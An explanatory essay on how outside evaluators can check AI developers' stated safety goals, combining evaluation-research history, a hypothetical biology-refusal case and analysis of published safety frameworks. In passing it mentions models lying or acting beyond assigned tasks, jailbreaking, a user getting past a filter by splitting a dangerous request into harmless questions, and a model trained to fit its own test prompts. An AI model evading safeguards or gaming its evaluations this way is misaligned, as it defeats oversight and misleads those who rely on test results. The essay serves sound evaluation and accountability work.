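# Verifying stated safety goals when the developer controls the measures and the system

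## The parties, the terms and the two kinds of control

Verifying a stated safety goal means judging, from outside an organisation, whether it has achieved a safety outcome it publicly claims. This is awkward in artificial intelligence because the company that states the goal also builds the system and produces most of the measurements outsiders rely on.

The *developer* is the company that makes the safety claim. The *evaluator* is the outside party that judges the claim, which may be a non-profit laboratory, a government institute, a university group or an auditing firm. The *declared goal* is the safety outcome that the developer publicly says it will achieve or has achieved. The *means* are the actions or safeguards the developer hopes will achieve that goal. The *measure* is the observable quantity people use to infer whether the developer has succeeded.

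### What developers build, test and publish

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. The developer adjusts those numbers during training, using text and other data, until the program responds usefully to a typed request, or *prompt*. Nobody writes the answers in advance or can work out from the numbers alone how the model will respond to every prompt, so developers have to test it. During training they save copies of the model, called *checkpoints*. Two checkpoints of the same model can behave differently, and the one a developer tests may not be the one it releases. The public uses a *system*, which is the released model together with the filters, standing instructions and tools the developer adds.

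In a safety test, evaluators give a model questions or scenarios and examine its responses. The American public broadcaster NPR reported in late September 2026, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that some tests assess what a system can do and others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. Evaluators also assess companies' safety procedures. Methods differ considerably in cost. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the British government's AI Security Institute described automated question sets graded by another model, sessions in which specialists try to get past a model's safeguards, and studies that compare people working with AI against people working with existing tools such as internet search. Automated tests are quick and cover many topics, but they do not resemble real use, and the institute advised against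 drawing strong claims from them alone.

Developers give their own account of safety in two kinds of document. A *safety framework* is a standing policy that commits the developer to specific safeguards at given levels of dangerous capability, such as added protections once a model reaches a certain level of capability in biology. A *system card* accompanies a new model and reports its test results and safeguards. System cards contain much of the evidence that developers have kept their framework commitments, though NPR found that they can give little detail about how the developer reached the results.

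### The biology example

In a hypothetical case, a developer's stated goal is that its released model gives no meaningful help toward building a biological weapon. The means are refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests, and a filter, a separate program that blocks dangerous exchanges. For the measure, the developer's staff write 2,000 test prompts asking for such help, run them in-house and count the refusals. The model refuses 1,990, or 99.5%, and the developer publishes that figure in the system card.

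Evaluators cannot directly observe whether the developer meets this goal. It covers every request from every user, however worded, for as long as the model is available, and most of those requests do not exist yet. It also involves a comparison, because "meaningful help" is help that takes a person further than a library or a search engine would have, and nobody can observe what the same person would have managed without the model. A year without incidents is weak evidence that the goal was met, since perhaps nobody tried to misuse the model. Staging a real attempt would be dangerous, so the AI Security Institute uses proxies, which are safer tasks that stand in for the harmful one, and holds that evaluators must then gather evidence that the proxies are appropriate.

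The developer observes 1,990 refusals and infers that the system meets the safety goal. That inference holds only if the 2,000 prompts resemble what a determined person would ask, a refusal actually withholds the help, the ten answers contained nothing of use, and the model behaves with the public as it did in the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure test results mean much outside the settings of the test. Conrad Stosz of the research non-profit Transluce still counts such results among the industry's best evidence on safety. The two views are compatible, because the best available evidence may still not show that the goal is met.

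### Control of the measure and control of the system

*Control of the measure* is the power to choose, run, score, repeat or withhold a measurement. *Control of the system* is the power to change the thing being measured, or to decide which version of it is tested. The two are easy to confuse because an AI developer usually holds both, though elsewhere different parties often hold them.

| Does the judged party control the measure? | Does it control the system? | Everyday case | What a better result can mean, luck aside |
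|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | A magazine buys a carpet cleaner off the shelf and tests it in its own laboratory | The product is better |
| No | Yes | A school prepares pupils for an exam that an outside board sets and marks | The pupils know more, or the school drilled them on likely questions |
| Yes | No | A gardener reports rainfall from a gauge in her own garden | More rain fell, or she moved the gauge |
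| Yes | Yes | A school teaches the pupils, writes the exam, marks it and decides who sits it | The pupils know more, the exam got easier, or the lessons followed the exam paper |

Choosing the measure includes choosing the comparison, and that choice can matter more than the scoring. In an article reprinted in *Readings in Evaluation Research* (Caro, 1971), the philosopher Michael Scriven recalled a test of special rug-cleaning powders by the American consumer group Consumers Union. The testers also tried a dilute solution of Tide, an ordinary detergent, which cost a tenth as much and cleaned best. A powder manufacturer running its own trial would have had little reason to include Tide.

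The last row of the table is worse than the two above it put together. Suppose that the developer in the biology example reports 1,990 refusals for its new model after 1,940 for the old one, a rise from 97% to 99.5%. Fifty fewer prompts got through. Perhaps the new refusal training works better and the model now recognises dangerous requests in wordings it has never met. Perhaps the model has not changed in any way that matters and the staff replaced fifty difficult prompts with plainer ones. Or perhaps they took the prompts that had failed and trained the model to refuse those, so that a mild rephrasing would still get an answer. In rough terms:

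change in score = gain in safety + change in the test + closer fit to the test

The system card supplies the left-hand side. One number cannot fix three unknowns.

An evaluator who holds one of the two controls can start to tell a change in the measure from a change in the system. If she controls the measure, she can write her own prompts, keep them secret and give the same set to the old and new models. The test then stays the same, and the developer cannot have trained on prompts it never saw. If she instead controls the system, through a stored copy of the old model that nobody can alter, she can ask the developer to run its new test on that copy. If the old model also scores 99.5%, the test became easier. She can use either control to check how the developer uses the other, but an evaluator who has neither must ask the developer to run both checks and report the results.

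An evaluator that controls the measures cannot entirely prevent a developer from preparing for them. A developer that has seen one round of the evaluator's prompts can guess at the next, just as schools study past papers even though the exam board in the table sets the exam.

A developer can publish a figure that overstates its model's safety without acting in bad faith. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that developers ordinarily test a model, fix it and test it again before deciding whether to release it. This is sensible engineering, but it is also how a system comes to fit a test, because the fixes go where the test found faults. An outsider cannot tell from the figure alone how much it overstates the model's safety.

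### Evaluation research and the self-evaluating organisation

The habit of judging an undertaking by its stated objectives comes from the evaluation of social programmes. In the 1960s the American government spent heavily on new schemes in education, housing, health and crime, and Congress, worried about whether they worked, began to require evaluations. The encyclopedia entry *Evaluation Research* attributes the field's rapid growth to that demand. Suchman's *Evaluative Research* (1967), an early and influential book in the field, sets out techniques for finding out how far a programme attains its social goals, what stands in the way and what else it causes. It also discusses administrators' resistance to evaluation.

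Edward Suchman's central idea was to treat a programme as a hypothesis. In a 1969 article that Caro reprinted, he distinguished everyday evaluation, which is any judgment of worth on any basis, from evaluative research, which uses scientific method to test the claim that "Activities A, B, C, will achieve objectives X, Y, Z". The claim includes intermediate steps between the activities and the objectives. In the biology example, the activities are refusal training and the filter, and the objective is the absence of meaningful help.

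Suchman assumed that the evaluator collects the evidence. He wrote that programme staff could directly answer few of the questions that mattered, and that the evaluator answered the rest through observation and analysis. In practice, evaluators were often less strict. In the article that mentions rug powders, Scriven complained that they still accepted unreliable claims from teachers and principals. They argued that cross-checking creates hostility and costs too much, which he thought was mostly an excuse.

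Suchman knew that administrators constrain evaluators, but he called these constraints interpersonal problems and warned against confusing them with problems of method. That distinction may be fair for a job-training scheme with an outside research team. It fails when the administrator has both kinds of control, because the constraints then determine which explanations of a result the evaluator can rule out, and that is a problem of method.

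The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that personalities did not fully explain the trouble. In "The Self-Evaluating Organization" (1972), now a chapter of his *The Art and Craft of Policy Analysis* (reissued 2018), he asked why organisations so seldom evaluate what they do. He at first thought it was bad that they didn't, but came to wonder why they ever did.

Wildavsky argues that a self-evaluating organisation would use its own analysis of its programmes to alter or abolish them. Its ideal member would be loyal to a way of solving problems, which involves clarifying the goals, relating them to different ways of reaching them, looking for the best combination, and changing the goals if necessary. Real organisations, in his account, attach their people to particular programmes and the clients those programmes serve. They also need stability to function, while evaluation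 implies change. Procedures become rigid too. According to a commentary in the St. Louis Beacon that draws on Wildavsky, bureaucrats' rules replace overall goals, which are sometimes vague.

Somebody then has to bear the burden of the change. An organisation can split itself into an evaluating part and an administering part, which leaves the lower levels to bear the burden of whatever the evaluators find, or it can try to shift the burden to other organisations. Either way, the people who hold the information have reason to dislike the inquiry. Even willing managers grow impatient, because evaluators struggle to deliver findings when a programme needs them. Wildavsky concluded that evaluation and organisation are somewhat contradictory.

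The essay argues from how organisations work, without measurements of its own, and Wildavsky's main subject was government. His opening question also fits AI developers badly, since they test their models all the time. But his point about who bears the consequences of an evaluation still applies. A finding that the goal is unmet can delay a release, and the staff who would make that finding work for the company that would bear the delay. This is a reason to expect reluctance about the findings that would hurt the company most, but not to presume that any particular figure is false.

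Public institutions have tried to address this problem through reporting lines. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office, which reviews the work of the International Monetary Fund, considers it critical that evaluators do not report to those in charge of what they evaluate. But an independent reporting line does not guarantee accountability, because those who receive the report need the competence, information and motivation to act on it (American Evaluation Association, 2025). A safety team may report directly to a developer's board rather than to product managers, but the board will not hold anyone to account if it cannot understand the findings or has no wish to act on them.

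### Who runs the safety tests in late 2026

Judging by the arrangements NPR describes, developers almost certainly run most of the tests on their own models, though NPR gives no count. AI companies routinely evaluate their models in-house. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom promotes laws for independent verification, estimates that there are a few dozen outside evaluators worldwide. These evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do.

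A developer can keep part of the control even over a test that an outsider runs. SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine the Astra model before release. It narrowed the scope of its assessment and received four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of such work, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio's specialists could draw on their own knowledge for the questions, but the time OpenAI allowed limited how many they could ask. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can nearly dictate terms.

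In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with almost as much access as an employee. At the end of that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document in which they voluntarily committed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. The evaluators who spoke to NPR said there are no standards yet for how they work with the companies or what their reports must include.

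## Restating the declared goal so that evidence could show it unmet

An evaluator needs to settle what a developer has promised before she asks for access or runs a test. Suppose she finds that the model in the biology example gives an answer that saves an attacker a day of reading. The developer claims only that its model gives no *meaningful* help, so it can reply that a day is not meaningful, and it could say the same about a week. No finding can count against the goal until somebody defines "meaningful", preferably before anyone knows the results.

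### Official goals and operative goals

Vague goals are normal in organisations. In "The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations" (1961), the American sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished between *official goals*, which an organisation announces in its charter, annual reports and executives' speeches, and *operative goals*, which it pursues through its actual policies. A hospital can announce that it exists to treat patients, train doctors and advance research without saying which comes first when money is short. The people who set its budget have to decide, and their decision reveals an operative goal. Perrow expected the people who handle an organisation's most critical task, such as raising capital or supplying scarce skills, to shape its operative goals most.

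In the biology example, suppose students complain that the filter blocks their coursework, and a week before launch, managers loosen it without repeating the test. The official goal has not changed, but the managers have put fewer complaints and an on-time launch ahead of it. An evaluator can look for such decisions by asking whether a bad test result has ever delayed a release and which checks staff skip when time runs short.

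The sociologist Irwin Deutscher warned in the 1970s of a *goal trap*, in which an evaluator who accepts the stated goal may carefully test for something nobody was trying to achieve. If the staff of a job-training scheme mostly try to keep teenagers out of trouble, an evaluator who studies wages will report failure and miss whatever the staff achieved.

The evaluator should judge an AI developer against its declared goal, because people outside the company rely on that goal. For a social programme, she might reasonably switch to the operative goals, meaning those the staff really pursue, but doing so here would excuse the company from its public promise. She should instead use the operative goals to decide where to look for failure, starting in this case with the loosened filter.

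### Checking whether a goal is ready to evaluate

In "Program Management and the Federal Evaluator" (1974), Pamela Horst, Joe Nay, John Scanlon and Joseph Wholey asked why evaluations of American social programmes had so little effect on decisions. They traced much of the trouble to the programmes themselves. Officials had often not defined their activities and expected results in measurable terms, and had no testable chain of assumptions linking their spending to the effect they wanted. Managers also often lacked the motivation, understanding, ability or authority to act on findings. Horst and her colleagues wanted evaluators to check whether managers could act on findings, whereas Gorton, in the doctoral thesis *Program Managers and Evaluation* (1974), assumed that federal managers could.

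That check became known as *evaluability assessment*. In Wholey's later versions, an evaluation is worth starting when the goals and the information people need are well defined, the goals are plausible, the evaluator can obtain relevant data, and the intended users agree on how they will use the results. For the biology example, the steps would run roughly as follows:

1. The evaluator identifies who will use the findings and for what decision, such as a board deciding whether to approve a release.
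2. She writes out the developer's intended logic. Refusal training and the filter stop dangerous exchanges, which leaves an attacker no better off than before.
3. She interviews staff and examines their work to see what they actually do. She might discover that the filter covers the developer's website but not the connection that other companies' software uses.
4. She judges whether the goal is plausible given what she found. A filter that misses half the traffic makes "no meaningful help" implausible.
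5. She works out what data would show success or failure, and whether she can get them.
6. She settles with the users what each possible result would lead them to do, and asks for changes to the goal or the means where either falls short.

Evaluators may disagree about what a goal contains when they write out its logic. Benedict (1973), in *The Goals Gap in Educational Evaluation*, field-tested a procedure for breaking a decision-maker's statement of intent into its component parts and found it somewhat unreliable. He then wrote a self-teaching module to help people use it more consistently. As a simple precaution, two evaluators can break down the goal separately and compare their lists.

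If an AI developer must agree to the restated goal, it can bargain the goal down to one it already meets. Revising goals with managers made sense for Wholey because the managers he worked with wanted to improve their own programmes. An outside evaluator should invite the developer's comments, but fix the final wording herself and publish it beside the original.

If the goal fails the assessment, she should report that nobody can evaluate it as stated, name what is missing and list what the developer would have to supply. Reporting "no evidence that the goal is unmet" would be misleading, since no evidence could have shown that. She may still be able to evaluate part of the claim, such as whether the filter runs on all the traffic.

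### What the wording of safety frameworks leaves open

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve published safety frameworks. Nine of them set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards. Some laws now require large developers to publish a framework. Outside groups grade whole frameworks, but an evaluator has to examine them sentence by sentence.

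The table compares three thresholds for biological weapons. The first comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind wording comes from METR, which quoted it in December 2025 from frameworks published earlier that year, so an evaluator should check for later versions.

| Framework | What the model can do at the threshold | Compared with what? | Words that need a definition |
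|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, a weapon | Not stated | "significantly"; "serious potential" for catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 | "meaningful" |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Give "uplift in reference scenarios" that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI | "low to medium resourced" actors; "severe" |

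A developer's promise concerns what it does after a model crosses a threshold, so the crossing alone does not break the promise. OpenAI promised not to deploy a model above its High threshold until the associated risks were "sufficiently minimized". An evaluator cannot test that promise without knowing how much remaining risk OpenAI would accept.

Elsewhere in the same policy, Anthropic sets a more specific threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It covers weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse, made by a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. An evaluator could design a study around that description. The threshold in the table has no baseline, so an evaluator would have to supply one.

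Including a number in a threshold helps, but the threshold can still be hard to test. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if AI systems could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of a doubling in the rate of AI progress. Doubling means two years of baseline progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the doubled rate is an 81-fold gain in one year.

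In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR examined the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. In its broader assessment, METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A cut-off of 2 is well inside that range, so the data cannot show whether Anthropic had crossed it.

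So informed people disagreed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it by then. By November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought they had.

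On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had reported that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the policy allows Anthropic to count a doubling that it will "observe or expect". But outsiders cannot check the expectation without seeing the forecasts.

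#### Who decides, and when the developer may depart from the rule

The developers decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees outside management. Both must approve a risk report only if the decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway.

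Even the main trigger for outside review depends on these internal judgements. Anthropic must obtain a full external review if a risk report covers a model that Anthropic has judged to be over the AI research threshold and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need. Its executives, board or trustees decide whether the omissions meet that standard. The trustees can also request a review in other cases. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the company's thresholds.

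An evaluator should also mark the clauses that let a developer depart from a rule. When OpenAI announced version 2 of its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic says it cannot commit to unilaterally following the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry, and it calls the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap public goals rather than hard commitments. If Anthropic misses a roadmap goal, an evaluator can report the miss but should not call it a breach of a binding rule.

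### Goals that change during the check

The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, contained a much simpler commitment. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unilateral pledge.

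Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others with weaker protections carried on, those others would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It now promises to delay in narrower circumstances, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build an equally capable model. That promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

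Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the change and the company's $500 billion in computing deals among his reasons to doubt Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of costly decisions that counted in the company's favor, including the delay of its Mythos model. Both men cited decisions as evidence of Anthropic's operative goals, much as Perrow would have. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, which makes those weaker evidence of what the company values.

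The new promise is much harder to check than the old one, though Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would make the world less safe. Under the old pledge, an evaluator had to find out whether the protections were in place and whether development had stopped. Now she also has to know how close Anthropic's competitors are, which the company admits it often won't know itself.

The evaluator should judge each decision against the version of the policy in force when the developer made it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) stated on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold, while conceding that such assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Version 2.2 applied to that decision, although the company replaced it two weeks later. Otherwise, a developer could use a later version to excuse an earlier breach, or be faulted for breaking a rule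 it had openly withdrawn before it acted.

An evaluator should report the withdrawal of a goal as a separate finding, stating what changed and whether the developer already knew it had missed the old goal. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The new version of its policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish a required safety margin, a sixfold increase in a model's scale, because its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. It removed the specific margin from the policy. Applying Wholey's criteria would have revealed that problem in advance, since the goal required data that nobody could obtain.

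A revision can also affect a result when nobody has missed anything. On 8 July 2026, a week before the date METR's review covered, Anthropic revised the AI research threshold. Under the new wording, a constant or slowing rate of progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic logs its revisions and keeps the old versions online, so an evaluator can test the same facts against both wordings and report whether the answer changes.

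### Evaluating without the goal

In "Pros and Cons about Goal-Free Evaluation" (1972), Scriven argued that evaluators who know what a programme is supposed to do look for that and neglect everything else. They label other results "side effects", even when those results matter more to the people affected. He proposed using a goal-free evaluator, who avoids learning the programme's aims, looks for its actual effects and judges them against people's needs.

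In the biology example, a goal-free evaluator would not be told the developer's claim about the system and would study what people manage to do with it. She might find that the system refuses to help with biological weapons but assists with fraud, or that its filter turns away nurses who ask about vaccines. A test built around 2,000 weapons prompts would not produce either finding.

An evaluator who ignores the programme's goals cannot determine whether the developer kept its promise, because that requires comparing the effects with the promise. Critics also object that she may replace the programme's goals with her own. And she could hardly avoid learning goals that a company publishes on its website.

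Goal-free work is still useful as a first stage, done by people who have not read the framework. A second team can then compare their findings with the declared goal. The goal-free stage comes first because evaluators cannot forget a goal once they know it. However, an evaluator who is hired to check a specific safety claim and has only a few days of access should use that time to check it.

### The biology goal restated

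Anthropic has published one safety goal with most of the parts an evaluator needs. In February 2026 it said it would build an internal method for finding *jailbreaks*, prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The method had to at least match the combined efforts of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find jailbreaks. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. Evidence could have shown the goal unmet because it had a date and a comparison. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and judged whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate". The goal also concerns a means of preventing misuse, so a developer could meet it while its model still helped an attacker.

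The developer in the biology example wants to claim the outcome itself. An evaluator could restate its goal like this:

> From 1 March to 31 August 2027, adults with a science degree but no specialist weapons training, using the released system through any public route, will have a success rate on a safe proxy task at most five percentage points higher than that of similar adults using internet search without an AI model.

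The goal is unmet if a controlled study finds a difference larger than the limit. Suppose 12 of 100 people succeed using search alone. If 15 of 100 succeed with the system, the difference is three points, which is within the limit. If 21 succeed, the difference is nine points and the goal is unmet. Before the study starts, the evaluator must also set a rule for results that chance could explain.

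The choice of five points is a judgement about how much added danger is tolerable. Nobody can derive the figure from the technology, and a government might reasonably demand a lower one. The developer may object to the number, but only before the results arrive. If the developer changes the model or the filter during the six months and nobody repeats the study, the evaluator should report the goal as undetermined from the date of the change.

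The developer's 99.5% refusal rate can no longer show by itself whether the goal has been met, because it does not measure how much better anyone did at the task. The restated goal is also narrower than the original, since it leaves out trained specialists and well-funded teams. A developer that meets it therefore still cannot claim that its model gives no meaningful help to anyone.

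## Writing down goals, means and measures together

The restated biology goal specifies what result would count against the developer, but not how refusal training and the filter are supposed to produce a good one. An evaluator needs both in writing, because she'll have to work out why the system gives too much help if that is what her study finds, or whether the safeguards are the reason if it gives very little.

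### From Suchman's chain to the logic model

Suchman described evaluation as a loop. People begin with a value, something they think is worth having. They turn it into a goal, choose a measure of it, plan an activity to reach the goal, carry out the activity and assess its effect. What they learn may change the value, and the loop starts again.

In the biology example, the value is protecting people from deliberately spread disease. The goal is the five-point limit on extra help, and the measure is the difference in success rates. The activities are the two safeguards, and operation means running them on real traffic. The effect is how much help an attacker gets once they are running.

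Suchman put the measure before the activity, whereas the biology developer built its safeguards first and then counted refusals. *The Process of Program Evaluation*, an undated teaching slide in the collections of the US National Library of Medicine, also puts measures third, after the objectives and the service changes meant to achieve them. It usefully divides measures into those of the problem, the process and the outcome.

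Evaluators later drew such chains as diagrams called *logic models*, which usually run from resources through activities and outputs to outcomes. Outputs are what a programme delivers, such as hours of teaching, and outcomes are the consequences, such as what the pupils learn. Alterman, Carmon and Hill (1984), in *Integrated Evaluation*, observed that decision-makers often care more about outputs because they are visible, while outcomes are open to interpretation. The developer's 1,990 refusals are outputs, and the outcome is the help an attacker doesn't get.

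### Implementation failure and theory failure

Suchman saw that a programme can fail because its staff did not carry out the plan (*implementation failure*) or because the plan was carried out but did not achieve the goal (*theory failure*). The American sociologist Carol Weiss developed the distinction in her 1972 textbook on evaluation. In her account, a programme is supposed to start a causal process that leads to the desired effect, and it can fail either to start that process or to get the effect from it.

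In the failing result from the restated goal, 21 of 100 people succeed with the developer's system and 12 of 100 with search alone. The filter may have covered only the developer's website, while the successful participants reached the model through other companies' software. Or the filter may have run everywhere, and participants got round it by splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions. Extending the filter would fix the first problem but not the second. The nine-point difference is the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell from the outcome measure which repair to make.

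To tell them apart, the evaluator has to measure the middle of the chain, for example by sampling 1,000 exchanges from each public route and checking whether the filter examined them. If it examined all of them, she can rule out missing coverage. If it examined half, she has found an implementation failure, but she still doesn't know whether the plan would have worked, because nobody has tried it in full.

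Good outcomes are ambiguous too. If 13 people succeed with the system and 12 without it, the filter may have worked, or it may have been switched off while the model knew too little biology to help. The goal is met in both cases, but in the second, the developer could release a more knowledgeable model next year and rely on a filter that has never run.

Traditional evaluation treated implementation as what Alterman and colleagues called a "black box" and inferred causes from the distant relation between programme and outcome. They proposed monitoring outputs continuously and studying how decisions were carried out. They disagreed with Peter Rossi and other evaluators who saw no reason to assess a programme's impact until monitoring showed that staff had delivered it as planned. They pointed out that merely announcing a programme sometimes has significant effects. An evaluator of a model already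 on sale has a further reason to measure outcomes immediately, because people may be getting dangerous help while she checks the filter.

### Can the goal come first?

In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), the American political scientist Charles Lindblom attacked the idea that officials should settle their goals before looking for means. Citizens disagree about values, he argued, and even a single official cannot rank her own in the abstract, because how much she wants one thing depends on what she would have to give up to get it. But she can compare two policies that differ in a few respects, and by choosing one, she chooses among values and policies at the same time.

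The developer's filter might have two settings. The lenient one blocks 95 of 100 dangerous exchanges and wrongly stops one student question in 100. The strict one blocks 99 and wrongly stops ten. If asked beforehand, the staff would have said that safety comes first. Comparing the settings forces them to decide whether blocking four more dangerous exchanges is worth wrongly stopping nine more student questions.

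Lindblom's argument about ends and means also applies to measures. If the staff choose a measure last, they tend to choose one they can produce quickly, such as a count of refusals. Managers then ask about the refusal rate, and engineers work to raise it. The goal of "no meaningful help" soon comes to mean "refuses our prompts", although nobody decided to change it.

What an evaluator should measure depends heavily on the goal, as an example from the American anti-poverty programmes shows. In *The Problem of Measuring the Impacts*, Morehouse described a cooperative that was building electric power plants in about 50 remote Alaskan villages. If the goal was to supply electricity, an evaluator could check fairly easily whether the villagers had it. But the federal agency behind the programmes said that making life easier in poor villages was not enough to justify the investment, and it wanted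 economic growth. A plant could therefore supply electricity and still fail by the agency's standard.

AI developers face a similar problem with *alignment*, the degree to which a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI also relies on proxies to measure it. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, staff who identify a type of failure often write a fixed set of tests for it and track the results from one model to the next. That is sensible, but a model that does well on those tests has only avoided failures OpenAI already knew about. The company also observes models in real use and sets AI agents to search for new misbehaviour, which should catch some of the others.

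#### The case for fixing measures in advance

Experiments need stable goals and treatments. According to Morehouse, a programme should have precisely stated intended results, a reasonably controlled setting, a treatment that does not vary in unplanned ways and enough cases to generalise from. Without a stable treatment, nobody can tell what caused the results. A developer that adjusts its filter every week during a six-month study fails this requirement.

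A developer that already has refusal rates, specialists' ratings and the results of a controlled study when it chooses its measure may be tempted to publish whichever looks best. This would give readers a misleading picture of the model even if every number were accurate.

Lindblom's method depends on taking small steps and correcting mistakes along the way. The political scientist Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that this works only when existing policies are broadly satisfactory and the problems and available means change slowly. AI capabilities change quickly, and nobody can correct a mistake that has already helped someone release a pathogen. On the other hand, Morehouse thought many of the programmes he studied were "explorations of problems, objectives, and means" rather than finished products ready for a test. Committing to measures early would have locked in the misunderstandings behind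 them.

While a developer is still designing its safeguards, it should revise goals, means and measures together. Once it makes a public claim, the evaluator should finalize all three on the same date, before anyone sees the results that will count. She can run a small pilot first. If almost none of her 20 pilot participants finish the proxy task even with the system's help, the task is too hard to reveal a five-point difference, and she should make it easier before finalizing it. She should leave the pilot results out of the final calculation.

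### What happens when the provider sets the target

Fixing a goal in advance achieves little if the organisation being judged has set it low. Goal Attainment Scaling, a method from mental health care, can be used to calculate how much difference a low goal can make. Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman proposed it in 1968 for community clinics, whose patients' problems were too varied for any single measure.

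For each goal, staff write down five possible results before treatment begins. The expected result scores 0, better results score +1 or +2, and worse ones score −1 or −2. Each goal also gets a weight for its importance. If x is the score on a goal and w its weight, the overall score is:

T = 50 + 10·Σwx / √((1 − ρ)Σw² + ρ(Σw)²)

The numerator is the sum of the weighted scores. The denominator is the standard deviation that this sum would have if each score had a standard deviation of 1 and each pair of scores had a correlation of ρ. Kiresuk and Sherman suggested ρ = 0.3, assuming that a patient who does well on one goal tends to do somewhat better on the others. Rescaling the fraction gives a score that should average 50, with a standard deviation of 10, if whoever wrote the levels predicted well.

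Suppose an AI developer sets three equally important goals, for filter coverage, refusals of unfamiliar dangerous prompts and the speed of fixing reported jailbreaks. It scores +1, 0 and +1 on them, respectively. Each goal has a weight of 1, so the weighted scores add up to 2. The denominator is √(0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9) = √4.8, or about 2.19, so T ≈ 50 + 20/2.19 ≈ 59.1.

Suppose the developer makes every expected level one step easier. It had expected the filter to cover 90% to 94% of traffic, so the filter's actual coverage of 96% scored +1. If it had expected 80% to 89%, the same 96% would score +2. With all three goals eased this way, the scores become +2, +1 and +2, and T rises to 72.8 even though the system hasn't changed. A developer that fell one step short on every goal would score 36.3 on the original levels and exactly 50, "as expected", on the easier ones.

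The weights matter much less here than the expected levels. If the developer doubles the weight of the two goals on which it did well, T rises only from 59.1 to 60.8. An outside evaluator with little time should therefore examine the expected levels first.

In Kiresuk and Sherman's original design, the clinic set a patient's goals before assigning the patient to a treatment, so the therapist did not write the standard for his own work. The calculation above shows that someone who sees only T cannot tell whether a provider set easy goals, though it does not show that providers do so. An evaluator of an AI developer can borrow the clinic's safeguard by having outsiders write the levels, and she should publish the raw result, such as 96% coverage, beside the score. Even a T of 72.8 means only that the developer did better than someone expected, and the system could still be unsafe.

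### Safety cases and the assumptions inside them

AI developers have a counterpart to the logic model in the *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long used safety cases for hazardous equipment such as nuclear reactors. The writer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each, explaining why the evidence supports it. Unlike a logic model, which goes from activities to an outcome, a safety case starts with the outcome and works back to the evidence.

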